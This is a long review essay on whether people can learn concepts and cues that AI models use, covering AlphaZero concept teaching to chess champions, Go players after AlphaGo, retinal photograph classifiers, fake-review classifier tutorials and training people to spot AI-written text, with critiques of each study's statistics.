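They removed the heatmaps from the test because an explanation can give away the answer. If a heatmap were always brighter when the model answered "wolf", people could predict the model perfectly without knowing anything about how it worked. Highlighting the word that activates a feature would also give away the answer in a detection task. A general explanation such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't reveal the answer for any particular text, but if it stays on the screen, the test measures how well people can apply an explanation they are reading rather than what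 they have learned. Removing the explanation may make little difference if it is five words long and easy to remember, but it should matter more for a paragraph of conditions and exceptions.

The results varied greatly with the task. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method, had a utility of 1.34 when the model was sorting huskies from wolves, largely by whether there was snow in the background. For leaves from two plant families, Grad-CAM's utility was 1.10. This was not a statistically significant difference from the baseline, but three other methods did help significantly. For two fox species that the model often confused, Grad-CAM's utility was 0.90, and none of the six methods helped.

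These ratios are hard to compare. People who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged about 82.5% accuracy with both the huskies and the leaves, but the utilities differ because the baseline group averaged 62% with the huskies and 75% with the leaves. Perfect predictions would have given a utility of about 1.62 with the huskies and 1.33 with the leaves. A utility of 1.33 could therefore mean complete success with the leaves but only a moderate improvement with the huskies. For features, the difference in d′ between the two groups would be a better measure, because it has no such cap and is less affected by a tendency to answer "yes".

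### Speed and retention

Testing people after every few examples produces a learning curve, which can show effects that a single final test would hide. In the leaf task of Colin and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps from the SmoothGrad method scored 83.0% after five examples, compared with 70.1% for the baseline group. After 15 examples, the scores were 86.3% and 78.6%. The gap narrowed from 13 points to 8 because the baseline group was learning from the examples alone. With more examples it might have closed, which would mean that the heatmaps helped people learn faster but didn't raise the score they could reach. The data are too imprecise to tell, because with about 30 people answering seven questions each, every one of these percentages could be off by five or six points.

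Another measure of speed is trials to criterion, the number of examples a person needs before they reach a set standard, such as ten correct answers in a row. (This criterion is unrelated to c.) The standard has to be strict. Someone who guesses on 100 yes/no questions has a better than even chance of getting six in a row right, but only about a 4% chance of getting ten. Researchers also need to report how many people never reach the standard, because averaging only over those who do will make a hard feature look easy.

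Fast learning may not last. A delayed test, perhaps a week later, uses new texts and doesn't show the explanation again. If a person's d′ goes from 0.8 to 2.0 with teaching and is 1.4 a week later, they have kept half of what they gained:

retention = (delayed − before) ÷ (after − before) = 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 50%

The first test after teaching also gives people practice, so some people should take only the delayed one. Colin and colleagues did not measure retention. They tested people minutes after teaching and let them consult a "reservoir" during the test so that memory would matter less. That was sensible for their purpose, and retention isn't always important. An auditor with a list of explanations on the screen can look them up, but someone who is supposed to notice a feature during ordinary reading has to remember it.

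### Why not just ask people whether they understand?

Ratings are much easier to collect than the results of any of these tests. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare two kinds of explanation for why a computer had labelled a product review real or fake. One was a list of reasons written by ChatGPT, such as that a reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The other highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier. The 166 participants saw both explanations side by side for six reviews and rated which was better, from −2 for the highlighting to +2 for the written reasons. They clearly preferred the written reasons, with average ratings of 1.31 for understandability and 1.33 for satisfaction.

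The participants evidently preferred the written reasons, but the study can't show that they learned more from them, because they never had to judge a new review or predict how either system would label one. The written reasons also weren't meant to describe how a classifier worked. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, and they prompted ChatGPT to explain its labels in similar terms. People may well find an explanation easy to understand because it repeats what they already believe. ChatGPT had also labelled all six reviews correctly, so nobody saw a convincing explanation of a wrong label.

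The ratings could not even separate understanding from liking. Understandability correlated at about 0.99 with satisfaction and at 0.95 with decision support, which included the statement that an explanation "helped me make a better decision". Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, attribute it to a general halo effect, and say that people's actual behaviour was outside the scope of the study. To test learning, the study would have needed another stage in which participants predicted the labels of, say, twenty new reviews shown without explanations.

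### Sampling people, texts and features

The same study overcounted its evidence. Its 166 participants each rated six reviews, and the statistical tests treated all 996 ratings as independent, but someone who likes written reasons for one review will probably like them for the next. The mistake doesn't threaten the main result. Even if each person's six ratings provided only as much information as one, the margin of error on the satisfaction score would grow from about 0.07 to 0.16, which is still small next to an average of 1.33. However, the study used only six reviews, so adding participants couldn't show whether the preference would hold for other reviews.

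The results of a feature-learning study may not generalise to other learners, who may start with different concepts, or to other texts. When one learner is tested on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't, d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.27, so a gain of less than about 0.75 could easily be due to chance. The invented learner's d′ didn't change, but one such test couldn't rule out a modest improvement.

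Features are the sample that researchers can most easily overlook. Anyone who had tested Grad-CAM only on huskies would have concluded that it teaches people a lot about image models. Similarly, a successful lesson on the Arabic-script feature would say little about a feature for flattery. If everyone in a study learns every feature, the uncertainty in the average gain is roughly:

(standard error)² ≈ s²(people) ÷ number of people + s²(features) ÷ number of features + s²(texts) ÷ number of texts

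Each s is the standard deviation of the gain across people, features or texts. Suppose the gain in d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people and 0.6 across features, and that there are enough texts to ignore the last term. With 200 people and four features, the standard error is 0.30, and doubling the number of people barely changes it. With 40 people and 24 features, it is 0.15. A study with fewer people can therefore be twice as precise if it covers more features.

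This formula works only if the features are a fair sample. An easily checked feature like the Arabic one would be a poor guide to how learnable features are in general. Researchers could draw a conclusion about the whole dictionary if they sampled features from it at random. If they teach only features with clear explanations, their results apply only to features of that kind.

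## What happened when experts were taught what game-playing and image models know?

The best-known attempt to teach people something a network had learned comes from chess. Schut and colleagues selected concepts from inside AlphaZero, rather than sampling them at random, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The preprint appeared in 2023, and the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores in more detail.

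### Finding a concept in a chess program

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search that explores where those moves might lead. The search produces a tree of lines of play, and the line it selects is in effect the program's plan. Schut and colleagues compared this plan with a line that the search had explored but rated lower. They reasoned that a concept that guides the plan should be more strongly present in the network's activations along the selected line than along the lower-rated one.

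As with an SAE, a concept here is a direction in the activations. To find it, they used convex optimisation, a class of problems for which computers can reliably find the best solution. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in the inferior line. The concept is the vector v that solves:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

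To calculate v·z, we multiply the matching entries of v and z and add up the results. If there were only three activations, their values might be (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the inferior one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would then meet the condition because it gives 5 for the chosen line and 3 for the inferior one, while (0, 0, 1) would fail because it gives 1 and 4. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, for the same reason that an SAE's training keeps most of its features at zero. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added inferior lines that branched off later in the plan, so fewer directions could meet the conditions by chance.

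They then looked for other positions where the same v met the conditions. Each became a puzzle, with AlphaZero's plan as the solution. In one, White has a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any label would oversimplify it.

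### Keeping the teachable and the new

This procedure yields many vectors, including some that fit only a single position and others that represent ideas every strong player knows. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

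The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles by learning to match the finished program's move probabilities, and the researchers tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. Students improved much more with the concept's puzzles, even when tested on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, students reached a level on the concept that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

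The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out a set of basic directions for each. In layer 19, one of the two layers they searched for concepts, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions of each set:

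novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

The error is the squared distance between v and the best reconstruction. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. By my arithmetic, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 of those would pass the second.

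The novelty score compares two collections of games, which is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games. The network also trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may represent them in more detail for that reason alone. The champions' failures on the puzzles are better evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar to them, though a puzzle can also be hard because it requires a lot of calculation.

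### Three phases with four champions

In the first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again, with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. The grandmasters had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. The researchers counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

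The grandmasters received no written explanations or names for the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues chose this method because it was simple and avoided the mistakes a generated description might contain. Chess coaches also teach with themed puzzles, so the format was familiar. The study therefore tested learning from worked examples, and a concept that people can learn this way might still be impossible to explain in a sentence.

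All four players improved. The preprint reports percentages and the journal version reports counts:

| Grandmaster | Before, preprint | After, preprint | Before, journal | After, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The preprint's percentages already imply such small numbers. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, four for each of three or four concepts. Scores of 41.7% and 58.3% correspond to 5 and 7 out of 12, and scores of 37.5% and 43.75% to 6 and 7 out of 16. By this arithmetic, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 52 after it, a rise from 25% to 46%.

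The journal's counts agree except for the fourth grandmaster, who has 15 puzzles in the last phase instead of 16, which makes the final total 24 of 51, or 47%. The journal's table still lists this player's gain as 6 points, which matches 7 of 16, but 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9. The discrepancy hardly affects the result.

The second oddity, which matters more, is the standard error. The journal version reports that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after teaching, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85. But the smallest standard error possible with these counts and this average is about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the published figures imply.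 This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

The improvement also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who solved no puzzles at the start and accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three together went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39. If the puzzles were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven.

### Did they learn the concepts?

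If the improvement was real, the grandmasters might have learned the particular concepts or something more general, such as that the answer in these puzzles is often a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas and so are less likely to be primed in this way. This is plausible, but a player who goes from zero to five correct answers after an hour of looking at solutions could have done so for either reason. Marking down correct moves with bad reasoning rules out some lucky guesses, but not the possibility that the players were searching harder for odd plans, since a player who finds such a plan by searching may also understand why it works.

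An untaught control group would help. Schut and colleagues had something close to one when they taught programs, because they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. None of the grandmasters studied random positions. The researchers could have tested each player on concepts that only the others had studied, without recruiting more grandmasters. If scores rose as much on those concepts, the players had learned how to approach AlphaZero puzzles in general.

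The new puzzles could also have been easier than the old ones. Dividing them at random prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, a player could easily get an easier set the second time. Schut and colleagues list this among their caveats, along with overthinking and differences in how teachable the concepts were. They say the study should be seen only as a proof of concept.

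A less obvious limitation is that every puzzle in the final test was an example of a concept the player had studied. Players who had learned to prefer long-term manoeuvres to direct attacks would do better on these puzzles, but they might also start to manoeuvre in positions where attacking was right. The study could not detect such false alarms because it included no puzzles where the studied concepts didn't apply. It tested whether players could use the concepts when they applied, which is in one respect harder than recognising them, but not whether players could tell when they applied.

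An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable test of whether someone has learned what AlphaZero knows, but a weaker test of whether they have become a better player. In some positions the second-best move may be almost as good, yet a player who chose it would score nothing. Another strong chess program could have estimated how much worse each player's move was than the best one, which would have shown improvement even when the player missed AlphaZero's choice.

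The grandmasters' comments are the best reason to think they learned more than a trick. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the black pawn is now on h6, which leaves the king exposed. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better with the pawn on h6 but losing without it. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster explained how a quiet queen move prepared a pawn advance, which they called "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

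Other comments included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These reactions are some evidence that the ideas were sound and new, since players at this level would probably notice if they weren't. But the players had the solution in front of them, and following a brilliant plan is much easier than finding one. Schut and colleagues also concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero's network would treat them as one concept. If the researchers can't say what unites the examples, the grandmasters may have learned several separate ideas.

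### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides far more data, but nobody controlled who learned what. AlphaGo, an earlier program that was partly trained on human games, beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). According to Scientific American, the quality of play was fairly uniform for 66 years, then began to rise after 2016–2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, such moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones.

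Go players improved modestly after a Go program became publicly available. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves from around that time. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises the Go research, reports that the gain they found was just over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones.

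One explanation for the improvement is that players copied the program. Choi and colleagues found that players' moves came to match the program's suggestions more often, and that the improvement was greatest early in the game. They point out that uncertainty is highest there, but the opening is also the easiest part to memorise because the same positions recur. Someone who had memorised the program's replies would score well without having learned any general idea. Copying is harder to rule out because a Go program also rated the quality of the moves, and it may favour the same moves as the programs that players study.

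Researchers disagree about how much of the change is imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people may be copying machine solutions and keeping them in use. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues argue that the programs also improve human reasoning and encourage players to innovate. Both could be true. Testing players on unfamiliar positions, as the chess study did, would help distinguish imitation from improved reasoning, whereas game records mix positions a player has studied with ones they have never seen.

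*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) looked at 1.3 million moves by professional Go players and found that they learned from AI once they could observe its reasoning, but not when they could see only its moves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that the shift came 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, around the release of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. Players could run Leela Zero on their own computers to analyse any position they liked. After the Lee Sedol match, they had only the games AlphaGo had played.

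This fits the idea that explanations help people learn, and it resembles the chess study, where the grandmasters saw whole lines of play. But the release of Leela Zero gave players an opponent that was always available and instant feedback on their mistakes, as well as access to the program's calculations. Any of these could have improved their play. To isolate the effect of seeing the calculations, researchers would have to give some players a program that shows only its chosen move and others the same program with its calculations visible.

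*Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, the nearest thing to a control group, did not improve significantly without access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, while their peers with access did. This is the best evidence in the Go research that the programs caused the improvement, because it compares players over the same period. But military service may leave less time for practice, and a change that isn't statistically significant in one group can be about as large as a significant change in another. Comparing the two groups' gains directly would be more convincing.

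### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Games may be a special case, since *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls them a rare example of machines shaping how people solve problems. Medical images provide another example. Neural networks can tell whether a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, comes from a man or a woman, but doctors had not known there was a visible difference.

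*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* shows how much information about sex the photographs contain. Clinicians without coding experience trained a model on 84,743 of them. Given one photograph from each sex, it would tell which was which about 93% of the time. On 252 photographs from a different source, an eye hospital, its accuracy was 78.6%. I calculate d′ values of about 2.2 for the original kind of photograph and 1.6 for the hospital's. In the hospital photographs, the model was right 85.4% of the time for healthy eyes but only 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision. This suggests that the model uses the fovea, but it doesn't show what a doctor should look for there.

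Oruç and colleagues tried to turn what such a network had learned into something people could use. According to the abstract reproduced by Bownds (2023), they trained a network to classify the photographs, studied visualisations made with interpretability tools, noted what they saw, and wrote hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that both ophthalmologists and people without medical expertise became better at telling the difference.

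This task has two advantages over chess for measuring learning. The correct answer is the patient's sex, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Clinicians also knew of no difference to look for, so an improvement is less likely to come from matching a familiar concept to a new label.

However, people can become good at this task without learning what the network uses. The visualisations gave the researchers ideas about how male and female eyes differ, and a difference can be real even if the network doesn't use it. The most informative photographs would be those that the network gets wrong. If people who had learned the cues made the same mistakes as the network more often than untaught people did, that would suggest they had learned how it classifies eyes. If they were right more often instead, they might have learned something about eyes that the network had only helped the researchers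 to notice.

People with no medical training got better at seeing the retinal difference, which specialists had not known about, although Schut and colleagues had expected only top experts to learn concepts in Kim's machine-unique region. A concept can apparently be missing from human knowledge because nobody had a reason to look for it. Eye doctors almost never need to guess a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, whereas chess players have spent centuries searching for better moves.

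## Have people learned the cues that text models use?

The chess champions learned from AlphaZero's lines of play, and the retina researchers worked from images. The equivalent experiment for a language model would teach people some of its features, then test those people on new text without the teaching materials. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, in 2025–2026 or earlier. Researchers have instead taught people the cues that simpler text classifiers use, or trained them to recognise a kind of text without looking inside any model.

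### The closest work on real features

In the user study for *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 experts read descriptions of features from GPT-2, a small early language model, and wrote phrases to match them. Each person got three descriptions in ordinary English and three in a structured notation loosely like the patterns programmers use to search text. The study covered 12 features in all.

Asking people to write a phrase that activates a feature is a reasonable test of whether a description conveys the core of that feature, because anyone can run the phrase through the model to check. It tests their grasp of borderline cases poorly, since they can keep to obvious examples.

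The researchers wanted to compare the two formats and tried to keep learning from affecting the results. Nobody saw the same feature in both formats, and half the participants started with each format so that practice wouldn't favour either. The study also used only features that had an accurate description in both formats, so we can learn little from it about the many features with poor descriptions.

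Other projects have taught people about language models without teaching them particular features. Kerrigan and colleagues trained their PhD students to use the feature-exploring tool, with a tutorial and practice questions on an example model. *PatchLens* (2026) randomly assigned non-experts to one of two interactive tools that explain how language models generate text. The researchers tested knowledge only afterwards, partly to avoid hinting at what the test would cover. Without a test beforehand, the study can compare the tools but can't measure how much participants learned.

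### Tutorials from a fake-review classifier

The largest attempt to teach people a text model's cues dates from 2020. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. Paid workers wrote the other half after imagining a stay. The main classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

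score = b + w(chicago)·n(chicago) + w(my)·n(my) + w(bathroom)·n(bathroom) + …

Here n is the number of times the word appears and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines whether a review is classified as fake or genuine, and word order makes no difference. The classifier correctly classified 86.3% of new reviews. The word "Chicago" counted towards "fake", apparently because writers of fake reviews name the city, while real guests mention particular places.

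These cues are easier to recognise than most SAE features, since anyone can see whether "Chicago" is in a review. The learner has to find out which words matter and which label each one suggests.

Lai and colleagues tried two kinds of tutorial. One was a list of six guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones describe rooms and locations more concretely. The other had ten example reviews. The learner guessed whether each was fake, then saw the correct answer and the ten most influential words, in red if they suggested a fake and green if they suggested a genuine review. The researchers tried selecting the examples at random, to cover as many important words as possible, and to repeat important words at intervals. A final version combined the guidelines with the examples that repeated important words.

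In the first experiment, 480 crowd workers each judged 20 new reviews with no help on the screen. The five groups given a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, and each did better than the group without one. The improvement was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Only two of the 480 people beat the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged.

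These scores measure how well people spotted fakes, which isn't quite the same as how well they learned the classifier's cues. A person who agreed with the classifier on 64% of reviews, regardless of whether it was right, would score about 60%. Someone who had only improved with practice might score the same, because the example tutorials gave ten rounds of guessing with the correct answers. The group given guidelines had no practice rounds, so its improvement is better evidence that people were using the cues.

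People's opinions of the tutorials were again a poor guide to what they had learned. About 90% of those who took the combined tutorial called it useful, a significantly higher share than for the random examples. But the random examples clearly improved accuracy, while the evidence that the combined tutorial did so was only borderline.

A smaller think-aloud study of 16 engineering students gives some idea of what people learned from the tutorials. All eight students who had seen the guidelines remembered a couple of rules and applied them. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words, including one who recited that "Chicago", "I" and "my husband" were deceptive. All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. A few worked out the general idea themselves, such as one who noticed that a review contained nothing specific, but another student decided that nobody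 would bother to write more than five lines. Memorising "Chicago" helps only with reviews that contain the word, so it is less widely useful than knowing to look for a lack of detail.

### When the help stays on the screen

Lai and colleagues suspected that people couldn't remember enough of the patterns, so their second experiment kept some help on the screen. Another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with one of six levels of help. Highlighting the important words in a single colour made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the classifier's prediction, a statement of its accuracy and the guidelines did not significantly improve people's performance further.

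Red and green highlights nearly reveal the classifier's answer, as did the heatmaps that Colin and colleagues removed from their tests, so the extra ten points aren't evidence of learning. People also made surprisingly poor use of the help. Anyone who saw the prediction could have scored about 86% by copying it every time.

A third experiment compared the SVM with BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained on the same reviews. BERT was more accurate, at 90.9%, but highlights based on it helped people less than the SVM's did. This was true of highlights from both BERT's attention weights, which show how much it draws on each word, and LIME, which fits a simple word-weight model to BERT's predictions for altered versions of a single review. People who had taken a tutorial did better with all three kinds of highlight.

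Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models produce more useful tutorials and explanations. That may be right, but everyone in this experiment had highlights during the test, so it can't show which model's cues people would remember better. The SVM's highlights were its actual weights, while LIME only approximates BERT. The attention highlights had a further disadvantage because they came in one colour, and one-colour highlights had not helped in the second experiment.

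### Predicting a model's answers

Scoring people against the model's answers makes more sense than scoring them against the truth if the aim is to learn what the model does. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) did this with 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. One classifier judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative. Another used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. To stop people from succeeding by judging the reviews themselves, Hase and Bansal chose items so that the model was wrong on half of them.

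In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new items. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new items again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In a second test, students saw an item and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an edited version of the item. In the second round of this test, they could also see an explanation of the original answer while predicting.

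The students tried five kinds of explanation: LIME, rules that nearly guarantee an answer, similar known cases, small edits that would change the answer, and a combination of all four. Across both tests, students averaged 62.7% on the film reviews before seeing explanations. The changes afterwards ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.8, and none was statistically significant. On the census records, only LIME brought a significant gain, of 11.3 points.

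The result for text is uncertain because the margins of error were between 9 and 13 points. The combined explanation could have raised accuracy by as much as 15 points or lowered it by as much as 7. The success with LIME could be due to chance. With ten comparisons, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time even if no explanation worked. Practice could also account for some of the gain, because no group studied the examples a second time without explanations.

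One item shows that an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation was that "bittersweet" was enough to make the answer positive. Students then had to predict the model's answer when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary". The rule didn't cover sentences without "bittersweet", and only 7 of 13 responses across all methods were correct. An explanation of a feature could have the same weakness if it covers only one of the things that activate the feature.

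### Fooling a model is easier than predicting it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought that predicting a model's output after seeing only a few examples was too hard a test. They used the same hotel reviews as Lai and colleagues, with BERT and a simple word-weight model as the classifiers. The 173 participants first guessed whether the model had labelled a review as fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit it to lower the model's confidence in its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's confidence updated as they typed.

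Each person trained on 20 reviews and was tested on ten, seeing one test review after every two training reviews. Explanations appeared only in training. Some people saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that traces BERT's answer back to individual words. Others saw highlights from a simple word-weight model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. This simple model gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2% of a large set of further reviews. A final group also saw a list of the simple model's 20 strongest words for each label. The table gives the results for BERT.

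| Explanation during training | BERT's answer guessed correctly | Test reviews where edits changed BERT's answer | Average drop in BERT's confidence at test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

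No explanation made people significantly better at guessing BERT's answers, and there is little sign that they learned to predict BERT at all. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that people judge these reviews with about 60% accuracy. By my calculation, someone who ignored BERT and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would match its answers about 58% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to BERT's.

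Yet the group with the word list changed BERT's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. This is the clearest evidence that people can learn a text model's cues and use them without help. The word list was no longer on the screen during the test, but about 18% of that group's insertions still contained words from it, much the same as in training. All groups could see BERT's confidence change as they typed, so trial and error alone doesn't explain the difference.

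The same people could fool BERT but couldn't predict it, probably because prediction requires weighing all the cues in a review against each other. To lower BERT's confidence, they only needed to find and change one cue. Recognising a feature is more like finding one cue, so the failures in forward simulation are weak evidence that people can't learn features. The edits also show that BERT responds to these words, just as ablation can show that a language model uses a feature.

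The advantage of explanations often disappeared once they were removed. During training, people changed BERT's answers 23.6% of the time with integrated gradients and 15.0% without them, but there was no significant difference at test. For the simple classifier, people who could see its word weights changed its answer on 36.7% of training reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. At test the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. The group that had seen the weights still lowered the simple classifier's confidence by about three points more than the other group at test. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but only at the 10% level according to its table, and the margin of error includes zero.

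### Learning to spot AI-written text

People can also learn to recognise a category of text from feedback, without any explanation. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. To make the passages comparable, they gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a Czech text to continue, and paired its continuation with the real one. Each participant tried to identify the human passage in 17 pairs. The control group learned their results only at the end, while the other group saw the correct answer after every pair.

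People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. These figures convert to d′ values of 0.55 and 0.19 for side-by-side choices. Accuracy rose over the session only in the feedback group. The rise was uneven, but the fitted trend goes from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last.

Participants tended to assume that the easier passage to read was the human one, and part of the improvement came from feedback weakening this assumption, though not removing it. Before choosing the human passage, participants said which of the two was easier to read, and about 70% of the time they chose the one by GPT-4o. Anyone who always picked the harder passage as the human one would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, which beats the feedback group's average. Feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Those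 without feedback were right less than half the time when they felt most certain, while those with feedback did well when they were certain.

People can be trained to recognise text written by AI, but nobody identified that category by looking inside a model. The correct answer depends on who wrote the passage, whether or not GPT-4o has a feature for AI writing. Some of the cues may not be typical of AI writing. In the example pair that Milička and colleagues print, the AI passage repeats "I love" in sentence after sentence. They had set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition.

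Still, the study shows that adults can get better at recognising a subtle property of text in a single session without being told what to look for. The same kind of training would be easy to set up for a model's features, because an SAE can supply the correct answer after every guess.

Explanations may help people learn more than examples alone, but the evidence is limited. In a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, described by Milička and colleagues, people received one of three short lessons before judging whether texts were written by a human or an AI. One lesson listed useful and misleading cues, another showed labelled examples with the cues explained, and the third compared a human text with an AI one. Accuracy improved after all three, but the improvement was significant only for the lesson with labelled examples. Because that lesson combined examples with explanations, the experiment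 can't separate their effects.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger experiment on the same question, in which 693 people each judged about 11 texts with an explanation beside every text. The explanations were live help, like the highlights in the second fake-review experiment, so the results don't show what people could do alone. In a pilot, some explanations seemed to favour "human" as the answer, so the researchers allowed for different effects on human and AI texts. This is a problem for teaching, because explanations like these could shift people's criterion without raising their d′.

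### What people could do without help

The studies differ in what they taught and in how much help people still had when they took the test.

| Study | What people were learning | Means of teaching | Help during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, first experiment | Cues to fake reviews | Guidelines, or examples with highlights | None | About 60% correct, better than untaught people |
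| Lai and colleagues, second experiment | Cues to fake reviews | Guidelines and examples | Red and green highlights | About 70% correct |
| Hase and Bansal, film reviews | How a classifier answers | Examples with explanations | None in one test, explanations in the other | No clear gain |
| Arora and colleagues, BERT | How a classifier answers | Highlights and a word list | BERT's live confidence, but no explanations | No better at predicting BERT, but better at fooling it |
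| Milička and colleagues | Human or AI authorship | Feedback | Feedback after each answer | 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% |

People kept some skill after the help was removed, but the experiments showed this only over short periods and with simple cues. The crowd workers in the first fake-review experiment went straight from the tutorial to the test. Those who edited reviews for Arora and colleagues had seen the word list a few minutes before each test review. Arora and colleagues chose this timing because students in Hase and Bansal's study had reported difficulty remembering what they had learned. None of these experiments tested people again days later.

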